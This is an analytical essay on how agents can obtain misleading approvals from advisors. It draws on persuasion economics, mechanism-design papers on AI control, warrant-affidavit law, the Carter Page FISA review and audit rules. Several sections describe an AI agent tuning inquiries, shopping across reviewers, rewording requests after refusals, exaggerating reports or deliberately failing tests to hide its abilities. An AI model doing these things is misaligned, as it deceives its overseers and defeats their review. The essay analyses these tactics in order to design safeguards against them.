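So far the agent has received its evidence by chance. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), the sender secretly chooses what to learn before deciding what to disclose. If the sender can prove anything better than the receiver already believes, she never acquires news better than the minimum her message requires. The advisor's standard therefore affects how much the agent finds out. For example, if a lawyer accepts a count of the storeroom, the manager will do that count.

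A duty to disclose everything can make this worse if the agent has no duty to look. Suppose the advisor would approve a plan with a 20% risk without seeing any evidence. An agent that must disclose whatever it finds gains nothing by searching, because it would be approved anyway and searching adds a 20% chance of losing that approval. This is another reason to list the required searches in advance.

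An agent can gain from choosing the evidence even when it designs the inquiry openly and reports the result in full. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. He must by law report the full outcome to a judge, who knows how he designed the investigation. Only 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, yet the prosecutor can obtain convictions in 60% of cases.

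The same numbers work for approvals. Suppose that 30% of plans are lawful and the advisor approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be lawful. With no inquiry, the advisor refuses every plan. With a perfect inquiry, the advisor approves 30%. The agent's best choice lies between these:

1. Of every 100 plans, 30 are lawful and 70 are unlawful.
2. The agent designs an inquiry that passes all 30 lawful plans.
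3. It makes the inquiry lax enough to pass 30 of the unlawful plans as well, or three in every seven.
4. A plan that passes is now lawful with probability 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%, so the advisor approves it.
5. The advisor approves 60 plans out of 100.

The agent can't get more than 60 plans approved, because at least half of the approved plans must be lawful and only 30 lawful plans exist. In general, if the share of lawful plans is below the confidence that the advisor requires, the highest possible approval rate is that share divided by the required confidence.

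This inquiry is worthless to the advisor. It leads to 30 correct approvals and 40 correct refusals, but refusing every plan would also give 70 correct decisions, one for each unlawful plan. A stricter standard helps a great deal. If the advisor requires 90% confidence, the approval rate can't exceed 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%, and the number of unlawful plans approved falls from 30 to about three. The agent then has to commission a much better inquiry to get any approvals at all.

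No real agent could tune an inspection to pass exactly three-sevenths of unlawful sites, so the 60% is an upper limit, but the method is familiar. An inspector whose route covers the storeroom and only some of the other buildings will pass every lawful site and some unlawful ones, and everything in his report can be true. Enron's narrow review by its own law firm worked in much the same way.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge allows for how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but a board member who sees only the word "passed" can't. If he mistakes the lax inquiry for a thorough one, he will treat as safe a plan that has an even chance of being unlawful.

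### Asking several advisors

An agent can also keep the evidence the same and go advisor shopping, which means asking several advisors, or the same one repeatedly, and using only the favourable answer. If each advisor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad plan, and their mistakes are independent, an agent that asks five advisors has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being refused by all of them and a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. With n advisors, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes one half at the seventh attempt.

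Shopping also makes an approval worth less to someone who sees only the final letter. Suppose 20% of plans are unlawful, as before, and each advisor approves a lawful plan 90% of the time. If every agent asks one advisor, 2.7% of the approved plans are unlawful. If every agent keeps asking until it gets an approval or has asked five advisors, 9.3% of the approved plans are unlawful.

If four advisors refused before a fifth approved, the plan is more than 99% likely to be unlawful. Each advisor approves 90% of lawful plans, so a lawful plan would almost never get four refusals in a row. The fifth advisor's approval letter looks the same as one the agent got on its first attempt, so anyone relying on it needs to know how many advisors the agent asked and how they answered.

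The 41% figure is based on advisors who make mistakes independently. Repeated requests to the same AI model don't meet that assumption, because they all go to the same trained network. If the 10% error rate means that the model always misjudges one bad plan in ten, asking five times about the same plan in the same words leaves the chance that a bad plan is approved at 10%. If instead the model's answers vary at random and one in ten is wrong for any bad plan, the chance is 41%. Most models probably fall between the two, so we can't tell from the single-attempt error rate how much a limit on repeated requests would help.

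Rewording the request can push the figure above 41%. The agent may learn from each refusal which fact caused trouble, and can leave that fact out next time. A wording that worked once may also work for other plans, because the same model will read them. Human advisors aren't fully independent either. Five lawyers who receive the manager's email will probably all approve the storeroom, because none of them knows about the 300 litres.

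### When legal advice improves conduct

Even a correct approval does no good if the agent would have acted the same way without it. *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988) examines people's decisions to seek advice before they act, whether such advice is socially desirable, and whether it should be confidential.

A simple example shows when advice changes a company's decision. A plan is worth 100 to the company but has a 20% chance of being unlawful, in which case the company is certain to face a penalty of 300. Without advice, the company goes ahead, because its expected gain is 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40. With accurate advice, it goes ahead only if the plan is lawful, which raises its expected gain to 0.8 × 100 = 80. The advice is therefore worth 40 to the company. Society gains the same amount if the penalty equals the harm that an unlawful plan does to other people.

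Now suppose that the authorities catch only one violation in four. The expected penalty for an unlawful plan falls to 75, less than the 100 the company makes, so the company will go ahead whatever the lawyer says. The lawyer's knowledge is therefore worth nothing to it. But if a favourable letter would persuade a court to cut the penalty from 300 to 100, the letter saves the company an expected 50 on each unlawful plan. The company then has an incentive to ask for advice and to withhold any facts that would make that advice unfavourable.

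The timing of advice also matters. Kaplow and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Advice About Information to Present in Litigation*, distinguished advice about a future act from advice during a lawsuit, which often concerns what evidence to show the court. Advice during a lawsuit tends to help the client, whether it leads to more or less information reaching the court. They concluded that only advice on contemplated acts generally steers behaviour in a desirable direction. That conclusion assumes the lawyer knows what the client is contemplating.

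People can seek too much legal advice even before they act, according to *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992). When courts determine liability correctly, people seek the right amount of advice about it under strict liability, where they pay for any harm they cause, but too much under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were careless. Under both rules, they seek too much advice about errors that the legal system is likely to make. A lawyer who told the factory that inspectors never visit the paint shop would be giving advice about such an error.

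### Mechanisms for AI agents

A company that deploys an AI agent can set the rules the agent operates under, including what to reward and what to permit. Economists call this mechanism design, and several 2026 papers applied it to AI.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models an approval decision based on the agent's own report. The designer can score the report against the outcome and set the threshold for approval, but these can conflict. Suppose an agent believes its plan is 85% likely to be safe, and approval requires a report of at least 90%. Under a common scoring rule that penalises squared error, reporting 90% instead of 85% adds an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, to the agent's penalty. If approval is worth 0.01 to it on the same scale, it will exaggerate, and so will any such agent whose true estimate is between 80% and 90%. A heavier penalty narrows that range but never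 eliminates it.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers an agent whose preferences and abilities are both unknown to the designer. The agent can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but it can't pass one beyond its ability. It can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it, like Grossman's seller, who can leave a box unlabelled but can't lie about the apples. This assumption fits test results better than written summaries, which an AI can falsify.

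In one of their examples, the designer tests the agent and then decides which actions to permit. If the more capable agents are also the better aligned ones, the designer does as well as if she knew everything about the agent. Capable agents have good reason to prove their ability because doing so earns them more freedom, and less capable agents can't imitate them. If the more capable agents are the more biased ones, they hide their ability because revealing it would cost them freedom, and the designer can do no better than give every agent the same permissions. An advisor faces a similar problem with facts, since an agent will volunteer those that widen its approval but needs some other reason to volunteer the rest.

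The agent must also do what it said it would. Bergemann and colleagues require a mechanism to deter "double deviations", in which an agent misreports its type and then disobeys its instructions. A manager who won approval for 900 litres by leaving out the paint shop, and then ordered 1,200, would have done both.

They also study a weak monitor that can observe how biased a stronger agent is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but doesn't know which action is best. The monitor can block the agent, limit its options or choose how to reward it. If the designer carefully picks the reward schedules the monitor can choose from, the agent takes the action the human wants, even when the monitor is biased and the designer doesn't know by how much. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use a weak reviewer, but the model is deliberately simple and assumes the agent responds to rewards exactly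 as the theory predicts.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that work over a long period. It separates verification, which limits the claims an agent can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the agent knows or does. For the factory's AI agent, an inventory that the reviewer can check would be verification, and a log of the files the agent opened would be monitoring. The designer can use future permissions as an incentive by withdrawing them if the log reveals an omission. Suppose an agent gains 10 by omitting a fact to get a bad plan approved, and would lose future permissions worth 100 if the log exposed the omission. The agent does better to disclose the fact as long as the log exposes more than one such omission in ten.

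## Deciding which facts must be disclosed

A company can penalise an agent for omissions only if it can say which facts the agent should have disclosed. It can test an omitted fact by adding it to the record and checking whether the advisor's answer changes. If the factory's lawyer rereads the manager's email with the paint shop's 300 litres added, the answer changes from "no permit needed" to "permit needed", so the fact was material. The manager didn't need to disclose the colour of the drums, because it wouldn't affect the lawyer's answer.

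### Correcting a warrant application

American judges apply this test to police applications for search warrants. An officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and a magistrate decides whether it shows probable cause. Probable cause is roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The suspect isn't there and normally doesn't know about the application, so the magistrate hears only the officer's side.

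In 1976 detectives in Dover, Delaware, wanted to search Jerome Franks's apartment for clothes that a rape victim had described. They swore that they had personally spoken to two people at the youth centre where he worked, who said he often dressed that way. Franks's lawyer wanted to call witnesses to show that the detectives had spoken to neither of them, and that the two had given another officer a "somewhat different" account. The Delaware courts refused because they never let defendants dispute the truth of a warrant affidavit.

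The U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) rejected that rule and set out a procedure:

1. The defendant identifies a false statement and offers the judge specific evidence that the officer lied or was reckless about the truth.
2. The judge sets the false statement aside and reads the rest of the affidavit.
3. If the rest still shows probable cause, the warrant stands. If it doesn't, the defendant gets a hearing.
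4. If the defendant proves the allegation at the hearing, the warrant is void and prosecutors can't use what the police found.

The justices thought magistrates were easy to mislead at one-sided hearings, because they don't know the facts that might contradict the officer and often have to decide in a hurry. The justices still excluded careless mistakes from the new procedure, and acknowledged that this left the magistrate as a suspect's only protection against such mistakes.

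When an officer omits facts, there is no statement to set aside, so judges imagine an application that includes them. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Stitsky* (2013) describes a "corrected affidavit", which contains the original text, the omissions the defendant complains about and any other relevant facts the officer left out. If it still shows probable cause, the omission wasn't material. The Supreme Court has never ruled on omissions, but every federal appeals court now applies *Franks* to them, as Hazen and Rayfield (2026) note in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the appeal of Steven Hecke, a convicted drug dealer.

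In 2019 a detective in Fort Wayne, Indiana, applied for warrants to track Hecke's truck and collect his phone records. He relied on an informant who had bought methamphetamine from Hecke. He didn't mention that the informant had three convictions for forgery, or that the police had promised not to pursue charges against him if he cooperated. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, considered the application with those facts added and agreed with the magistrate that there was probable cause. The informant's knowledge was recent, detailed and first-hand, and police surveillance had confirmed parts of it. In an earlier case, *Glover*, the same court had required a hearing because the informant's tip gave little detail and the police had barely checked it. Whether an informant's criminal record is material therefore depends on the other evidence in the application.

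Hecke's lawyers object that this version of the test is too lenient toward the detective. The court adds the missing facts but still accepts everything else he swore to, including his account of the surveillance, even though he left out the facts that hurt his case. They also dispute the court's assumption that any magistrate would have guessed the informant had a criminal record and a deal. Three convictions for dishonesty and a promise made on the day of the interview are worse than most people would guess.

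The objection about trust is sound, and it also applies to consultations. An advisor who learns that an agent deliberately withheld an unfavourable fact has reason to doubt the agent's other claims, especially those nobody else has confirmed. The corrected record should therefore include the evidence that the agent withheld the fact.

The test sometimes invalidates a warrant. In *State v. Missouri*, a South Carolina drug case, an appeals court held that the magistrate could not have found probable cause if the detective had disclosed the omitted facts. The state's highest court rejected the argument that this holding misapplied *Franks*.

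Appeals courts disagree about whether a judge may infer that an officer was reckless because the facts he left out were important. That question matters less when deciding whether an approval covers a plan.

### Two facts that matter together

Suppose a firm that collects debts for other companies uses an AI agent to plan its messages. In June the agent asks a reviewer to approve a text message asking 40,000 people to pay what they owe. The agent accurately describes the wording, sending times and number of recipients, but doesn't mention that the firm compiled the list of recipients in March, or that in April 1,200 people on the firm's books demanded in writing that it stop contacting them.

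The relevant law is in the U.S. Code, under *Communication in connection with debt collection*. Once a consumer tells a debt collector in writing to stop contacting them, the collector must not contact them again about the debt, with three exceptions. It may say that it is ending its efforts, that it or the creditor may use a remedy they ordinarily use, or that one of them intends to use a particular remedy. If the consumer mails the notice, it takes effect when the collector receives it. A message that asks for payment fits none of the exceptions.

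| Facts added to the request | What the reviewer might reasonably conclude | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The list is current and nobody on it has objected | Approve |
| The list dates from March | Some phone numbers may be out of date | Approve |
| 1,200 people sent demands in April | The firm took them off the list when their letters arrived | Approve |
| Both | The list is older than the demands, so the 1,200 are still on it | Refuse |

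An agent that tested each fact separately would conclude that neither was material, and the firm would then send up to 1,200 unlawful messages. A more suspicious reviewer who saw only the date might have asked what had changed since March, but the agent can't count on that.

Facts therefore need testing in combination. Ten omitted facts can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. It is quicker to add all the omitted facts at once and compare the new answer with the original. If the answer changes, removing the facts one at a time helps show which of them matter. In this example, removing either fact restores the approval, so the reviewer needed both.

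This shortcut can miss facts that should be disclosed. Suppose the agent also left out a reassuring fact, that the firm's software automatically blocks messages to anyone who has demanded no contact. With all three facts in the record, the reviewer approves again, and the omissions seem harmless. But the approval now depends on the software working, and the reviewer might want to see it tested before 40,000 messages go out. An agent should also disclose any fact that would change the answer if one of the reassuring facts turned out to be wrong.

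Judges have seen similar combinations of omissions in warrant cases. *United States v. C Harris*, on OpenJurist, reproduces a trial judge's ruling about a detective whose affidavit concealed that a visit had taken place at least a week earlier. The judge found that the detective's omissions, "both individually and in their cumulative effect", suggested a deliberate attempt to make the evidence look more current than it was.

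The test is easiest to apply afterwards, when an auditor has both the record and the omitted facts. Beforehand, the agent has to predict the advisor's reaction, since it can't ask about a fact without disclosing it. This is a reason to disclose more than the test requires. In the First Circuit's *United States of America v. John B. Stewart* (2003), the judges urged the police to disclose "all non-trivial information" but said that only material omissions would entitle a defendant to a hearing. An organisation can do the same by telling agents to disclose any fact that could plausibly matter, while cancelling approvals only when the corrected record would change the advisor's answer.

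### Fair presentation

Insurers have the same problem as magistrates, because the applicant knows far more about the risk than they do. The United Kingdom's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys cover. It can do this in either of two ways:

- It discloses every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know.
- Failing that, it discloses enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions.

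A business knows what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. That includes anything they suspected but deliberately avoided confirming, which is close to the American idea of willful blindness. The business also ought to know what a reasonable search would have revealed, including a search of information that other people hold.

For the debt-collection agent, a reasonable search would surely include the file of people who had demanded not to be contacted. If the agent said prominently that the list was three months old and that nobody had checked it against later demands, it would probably satisfy the second option without giving the 1,200 figure. But that option protects the insurer only if the insurer then asks. The Act also excuses a business from volunteering facts that the insurer already knows, or is presumed to know from its experience of the trade. The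 Seventh Circuit reasoned similarly when it assumed the magistrate would guess at the informant's past.

A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement about whether to take the risk, and on what terms. The Act's examples include unusual facts about the risk and "any particular concerns which led the insured to seek insurance cover". The second example is useful for consultations too, because an agent seldom asks for approval without some reason for doubt, and the advisor should know that reason.

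The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, this requirement is aimed at "data dumps", in which an applicant hands over an overwhelming amount of undigested information, and at presentations that are too brief or cryptic. An agent that attached all 40,000 account records and mentioned the April letters on page 900 would have disclosed the letters without presenting them fairly.

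An insurer has a remedy for a breach only if it can show that it would otherwise have refused the cover or offered different terms. This is the corrected-record test applied to a wider duty of disclosure. The Act is a better model than *Franks* for judging an approval because it provides a remedy even for an innocent breach, though the remedy varies with the policyholder's state of mind.

### When the other side is absent

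An insurer can protect itself by asking questions or charging more, but a person whose phone the government wants to tap can do neither because the application is secret. Courts that hear only one side therefore expect the applicant to disclose the points against its own case. English courts call this the duty of full and frank disclosure.

The FBI owes such a duty to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents. The court's rules require every application to contain all material facts but don't define "material". FBI policy defines material facts as those relevant to the court's decision on probable cause, and requires every factual statement to be "scrupulously accurate". Justice Department lawyers write the application from what the investigators tell them, and senior officials approve it before it reaches a judge.

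Between October 2016 and June 2017 the FBI obtained four surveillance orders against Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of working with Russia. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors and omissions. Seven were in the first application and reappeared in all three renewals.

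The most striking omission was Page's relationship with another US government agency, which had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his meetings with Russian intelligence officers, and one of its employees thought he had been candid about his contact with one of them. The FBI cited his contact with that same officer as a reason to suspect him. Contact with a Russian intelligence officer is much less suspicious when the person reports it to the US government.

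The FBI had received this information in August 2016. In September, the lawyer drafting the application asked the FBI's case agent whether Page had any relationship with the other agency. The case agent placed the relationship in 2004 to 2007 and called it "dated" and "outside scope". In June 2017, before the last renewal, an FBI supervisor wanted a definite answer. An FBI lawyer obtained an email from the other agency and inserted "not a source" before forwarding it, and the supervisor signed the renewal application.

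The applications also included favorable evidence while omitting evidence that contradicted it. The first application quoted remarks Page had made to an informant that seemed to support the case, but left out contradictory remarks he had made to informants, including his claim that he had "literally never met" the campaign's manager. Much of the case relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer. When the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, the source contradicted important parts of those reports. The last two renewals described the source to the court as "truthful and cooperative" but didn't mention the contradictions.

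The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had misled anyone on purpose, but it received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. It concluded that the errors, taken together, made the case for probable cause look stronger than it was, but declined to guess whether the officials or the court would otherwise have decided differently. In most instances, the FBI staff said they did not know why they had not passed a fact on, that it might have been an oversight, or that they had not thought it relevant or important. The office suspected that the staff had substituted their own judgement for that of the lawyers and the court.

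### What the file check missed

The FBI already had a safeguard against inaccurate applications. Since 2001 its "Woods Procedures" had required an investigator to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor to check it. To find out whether the failures in the Page case were unusual, the inspector general looked at 29 other applications from 2014 to 2019. The results appear in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021):

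- The Justice Department reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court. It considered four of them material and said that none affected probable cause.
- In another 209 places the file lacked adequate support for a statement, though the FBI later found the support elsewhere.
- Out of more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete file.

Two of the four material errors were omissions. One application included the target's expression of support for an organisation but left out that he had apparently made it to provoke the police. The other omission was a required statement about an informant's reliability.

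The audit can't show whether omissions like those in the Page case were rare, because the auditors only compared the statements in each application with its file and did not look for relevant facts that the FBI had left out. An application can pass that check even if the most important fact is missing. Lawfare, a website about national security law, described the mistakes as mostly technical and pointed out that none had affected the court's decisions. That is a fair reading of the 209 errors, most of which were wrong dates, typing mistakes and small departures from a source document.

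After the 2019 review, the FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective actions. New forms and checklists prompt investigators for relevant information. Since July 2021, the investigator on the case, rather than a headquarters manager who knew it less well, has normally sworn to the application. The Justice Department also stopped telling FBI offices in advance which applications it would review. In May 2020 it began "completeness reviews", in which it checks a sample of cases for material facts that the application omitted.

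The completeness reviews are the most promising change because they look for omissions. By September 2021 officials had said that the reviews were useful and slow, but the audit did not report how many omissions they had found. All 29 applications in the audit predated the reforms, so their errors don't show whether the reforms work.

### Who decides what is material

In all these systems, the agent first decides which facts matter. An honest agent may get this wrong because it doesn't know the law it is asking about, and an agent that wants the approval has a reason to get it wrong. An organisation can reduce this discretion in several ways, each with drawbacks.

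A fixed questionnaire lets the advisor's side decide what is material. It takes little effort to use, and a false answer is easier to prove than a misleading silence. Under British law, consumers who buy insurance only have to take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything, so an insurer that wants to know something has to ask. But a questionnaire covers only what its designer foresaw. A form written before the firm used AI agents might include a question about whether the message complies with the law on calling hours but none about the age of the list. The Page case also shows that the right question isn't enough if the agent answers from memory or summarises the evidence. The form should require the underlying document, and the advisor should get it directly from whoever holds it.

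A mandatory section for adverse facts can catch what nobody foresaw. The agent has to state the strongest reasons for refusing the request, or declare that it searched and found none. This makes an omission easier to identify later, because leaving the section blank amounts to a claim that someone can check. But the agent can fill the section with harmless objections, such as that some recipients may find the message annoying. The first Page application included denials he had made in two news articles and a letter to the FBI's director, but left out those he had made to informants without knowing that the FBI was recording him, which were arguably better evidence. It would help to have the section written by someone with no interest in the approval, though a second person or system would then have to read the whole file.

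Disclosing everything removes the agent's choice of facts, but leaves the advisor to sort through them. Reading 1,200 letters at one a minute would take a person 20 hours, and the account records would take far longer. The advisor might also see private information irrelevant to the decision. An advisor with limited time will depend on whatever the agent puts first, like Milgrom's buyer, who could absorb only a few pieces of data. Full disclosure works well when the files are small or the advisor has a good way to search them.

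For routine requests, a questionnaire with documents attached is probably the best start, because the same few facts decide most cases. For unusual or dangerous plans, the questionnaire also needs a section for adverse facts, and the reviewer needs access to the full file. The debt-collection firm could require the date of the list, the number of no-contact demands received since then, and a report showing that it had removed those people. Its agent would also have to name any other fact that had made it hesitate, and the reviewer could open the April letters if the numbers didn't match.

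## How the advisor can question, verify and limit an approval

Even with a questionnaire or an adverse-facts section, the advisor still relies on what the agent chose to write. The advisor can also ask questions, check the answers with a source the agent doesn't control, and state in the approval which facts it depends on. Lawyers, tax advisers and auditors have rules about when they must take these steps.

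### When an advisor has to ask

Lawyers may normally believe their clients. But the American Bar Association's (ABA) *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) requires a lawyer to look beyond what the client says when the facts the lawyer already knows establish a "high probability" that the client wants help with a crime or fraud. A lawyer who deliberately avoids inquiring is willfully blind and counts as knowing about the crime or fraud. The ABA is the main national body for American lawyers, but its model ethics rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them.

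In one of its examples, a lawyer in rural North Dakota gets a call from a long-standing client who wants to set up a company to buy a ranch. She doesn't have to question whether the purchase is legitimate, but she would have to if the caller were a stranger who said he had just won several million dollars in Las Vegas.

If the client refuses to provide the information, the lawyer must turn down the work or withdraw. If the client promises it but stalls, or sends only part of it, the lawyer must press for the rest and withdraw if that fails. They can't avoid these duties by agreeing that the lawyer won't consider whether the transaction is legal. After a reasonable inquiry, however, the lawyer can ordinarily believe an otherwise trustworthy client even if some doubt remains.

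This trigger would not have helped the furniture factory, because nothing in the manager's email about thinner suggested a crime. The rules for tax advice set a lower threshold. The Treasury Department's *Requirements for written advice* (2014), section 10.37 of its Circular 230 rules, covers professionals who give written advice on federal tax. They must make reasonable efforts to establish the relevant facts. They can't base their advice on unreasonable factual assumptions, or rely on a client's statement if they know, or reasonably should know, that it is "incorrect, incomplete, or inconsistent". The Treasury can censure advisers who break these rules or bar them from practising before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS (2024) has since announced proposals to amend Circular 230, so the current wording may differ.

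The word "incomplete" is the most useful part of that rule because it applies even when the advisor doesn't suspect the agent of anything. The factory's lawyer knew that the fire rules count everything on the site, but the email gave a figure for only one room. Under the tax standard, the lawyer should have asked what was in the other buildings. The manager would then have had to look up the paint shop's 300 litres or tell a lie that someone could later prove.

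### A duty to ask in every case

In August 2023 the ABA's House of Delegates went further, voting 216 to 102 to amend Model Rule 1.16, according to Money Laundering News' *American Bar Association Revises Model Rule of Professional Conduct* (2023). A lawyer must now "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation" before accepting it and throughout the work, even if nothing has triggered the inquiry.

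The Standing Committee on the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct (2024) attached the amendment and its official comments to a draft letter asking the state's supreme court whether to consider it. In one example from the comments, a client who has always bought local property with a loan from a local bank asks for a multi-tier corporate structure in another state and wants to pass the money through the lawyer's trust account. The change is a reason to ask new questions, however well the lawyer knows the client.

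The depth of the inquiry depends on the risk. In another opinion, issued in 2024, the ABA expects more than a "perfunctory" inquiry but does not require a "dragnet-style operation", according to a summary by Spahn, a lawyer at McGuireWoods. One warning sign is a client who rushes the lawyer, perhaps hoping to finish before anybody notices any misconduct.

The ABA committees that proposed the amendment said it created no new obligations. Wernz (2023), in *The Lawyer as Private Investigator*, disagreed, pointing out that the ethics rules often depend on what a lawyer knows but seldom require the lawyer to find out. The new duty also lacks the word "reasonable", which appears throughout the other rules. In one of his examples, a doctor rates a client's injury as permanent. Two months later, during settlement negotiations, the client recovers completely and doesn't tell the lawyer. After 42 years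 of giving ethics opinions, Wernz could not say whether the lawyer would break the new rule by failing to ask. The question is easier for someone judging an approval, because an advisor who relies on a two-month-old fact that could have changed should ask whether it has.

*The Amendments to Rule 1.16* (Gross, 2026) explains that New York's version, which took effect on 1 July 2026, restores the word "reasonable". It requires reasonable efforts in proportion to the lawyer's practice, resources and familiarity with the client. It also protects a lawyer who reasonably but wrongly believed the inquiry was sufficient. By March 2026, six states had adopted changes similar to the ABA's, according to the D.C. Bar's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026). The committee behind that report preferred to amend only the comments to D.C.'s rule, and thought that work such as routine estate planning needed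 no inquiry.

| Rule | What triggers an inquiry | How far the advisor must go |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 491 | Known facts show a high probability of crime or fraud | A reasonable inquiry, after which some doubt may remain |
| Circular 230, section 10.37 | Any written tax advice, and especially a client statement that looks wrong, incomplete or inconsistent | Reasonable efforts to establish the relevant facts |
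| ABA Model Rule 1.16 (2023) | Every matter, and again when circumstances change | In proportion to the risk |
| New York Rule 1.16 (2026) | Every matter, at the start and throughout | Reasonable efforts, in proportion to the lawyer's practice and resources |

### Whether clients will say less

Critics of these duties argue that clients will tell their lawyers less if the lawyers act as investigators. Wernz quotes a Minnesota decision that refused to make lawyers check their clients' claims and report the results to the other side, partly because that would undermine trust. The New York County Lawyers Association (NYCLA, 2026) opposed an earlier draft of New York's rule and warned that clients might become less willing to share information. It cited an article arguing that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's monitoring and reporting duties gave clients new reasons to keep things from their lawyers.

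A lawyer can explain the reason for the questions. Washington Lawyer (2020), a bar magazine, suggests telling the client that the information is necessary to protect them from liability and that asking for it is not an accusation. Questioning a client is also different from reporting one. The ABA has opposed bills that would make lawyers file reports on their clients' suspicious transactions. Under the ABA's own rules, a client who admits to an unlawful plan mainly risks losing the lawyer, although exceptions allow the lawyer to disclose some crimes and frauds.

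This should reassure clients who want a correct answer. It won't persuade clients who only want a letter, but they already had a reason to withhold facts. The objection is strongest for a client who isn't sure whether he has done something wrong and might have mentioned it in a relaxed conversation. Neither Wernz nor NYCLA offers data on what clients disclose, so it is hard to say how much the duty reduces disclosure. An advisor can probably limit this effect by asking every client the same basic questions, so that a question doesn't imply suspicion.

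### Questions from an AI reviewer

Asking questions takes an AI reviewer little effort, so it doesn't need to wait for a warning sign. It can break the relevant rule into parts, check that the record contains a fact for each part, and ask about the gaps. For the fire permit, it would need the type of liquid, the amount in every building and the date of the count. The company can let the reviewer leave a request undecided until it has the answers, as a lawyer would decline to give an opinion without the necessary facts.

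A lawyer's withdrawal is a stronger deterrent than an AI reviewer's, because the client has to find another lawyer and explain the plan again, which takes time and money. An AI agent can submit a new request in seconds, perhaps to a new copy of the reviewer that has no record of the unanswered question. The system therefore needs to store unanswered questions with the plan, where every later reviewer will see them.

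A lawyer who avoids learning the facts may face criminal charges, a lawsuit or professional discipline. An AI reviewer has no licence to lose, and if its developer rewarded it for clearing requests quickly, it may have learned to ask too few questions. The developer can test for this by submitting requests with a known gap in the facts and counting how often the reviewer asks about it.

Familiarity is also less useful with an agent. The North Dakota lawyer can trust a client who has been honest for 20 years, but an agent's good record may be weak evidence of how it will behave after the developer updates the underlying model.

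### Checking the answers at the source

A lawyer depends heavily on the client for facts, but an auditor can often get them from someone else. In Britain, section 499 of the Companies Act 2006 gives auditors access to a company's books and accounts at all times. They can also require explanations from its directors and employees.

Auditors can also use confirmation, asking a third party such as a bank or a customer whether the client's figure is right. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, rewrote its confirmation rules in *AS 2310* (2023). The new rules apply to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*.

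An auditor checking cash held by a third party must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outside source, according to Journal of Accountancy's *New PCAOB standard addresses confirmation in audit*. "Negative" requests, which ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong, aren't enough by themselves, since no reply may mean that nobody opened the letter.

These rules would have excluded the trustee's screenshots that Wirecard's auditor accepted. They help less when the bank's own employees are lying. The factory's lawyer could use the same method by asking the company's chemical supplier how much thinner it had delivered to the site. The lawyer should find the supplier's address independently rather than take it from the manager's email.

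Auditors also have managers sign a letter confirming what they have said. The PCAOB counts these written representations as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. The letters reduce misunderstandings and record who said what. They also go out of date, so under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* (2017), a former auditor should get an updated letter from the managers before an old report appears again alongside newer accounts.

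### Penalties for misleading an auditor

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 13b2-2 forbids directors and officers to make a materially false or misleading statement to their company's auditor, or to leave out a material fact if the omission makes their statements misleading. The rule also forbids them, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor if they knew, or should have known, that this could make the accounts materially misleading.

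Section 501 of the British Act makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor information that is misleading, false or deceptive in a material respect. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Delaying an answer to an auditor's question is a lesser offence, unless answering promptly wasn't reasonably practicable.

Someone who volunteers nothing and waits for a question can often avoid breaking these rules. Section 418, as Parliament passed it in 2006, deals with that person. It requires the directors' annual report to state two things about each director:

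1. As far as the director is aware, the auditor has all the information it needs for its report.
2. The director has taken all the steps he ought to have taken to find such information and make sure the auditor has it.

If the statement is false, a director who knew that, or was reckless about it, commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to stop the report's approval. The offence also carries up to two years in prison.

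Section 418 is the best of these models for a consultation because it covers both withholding facts and avoiding learning them. The factory manager could not honestly sign such a statement about the storeroom without checking the site total and passing it on. Its weakness is that directors sign the same words every year, so the statement can become a formality.

### Whether these rules change behaviour

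There is only weak evidence that a duty to verify makes advisors do so. When the PCAOB replaced its confirmation standard, it reported in the Federal Register (2023) that inspectors were still finding problems with auditors' use of confirmation. It had also brought enforcement cases over failures such as losing control of the process, although the old standard already required auditors to keep control. So a clear duty did not ensure that advisors did the work, though they might have done less without it.

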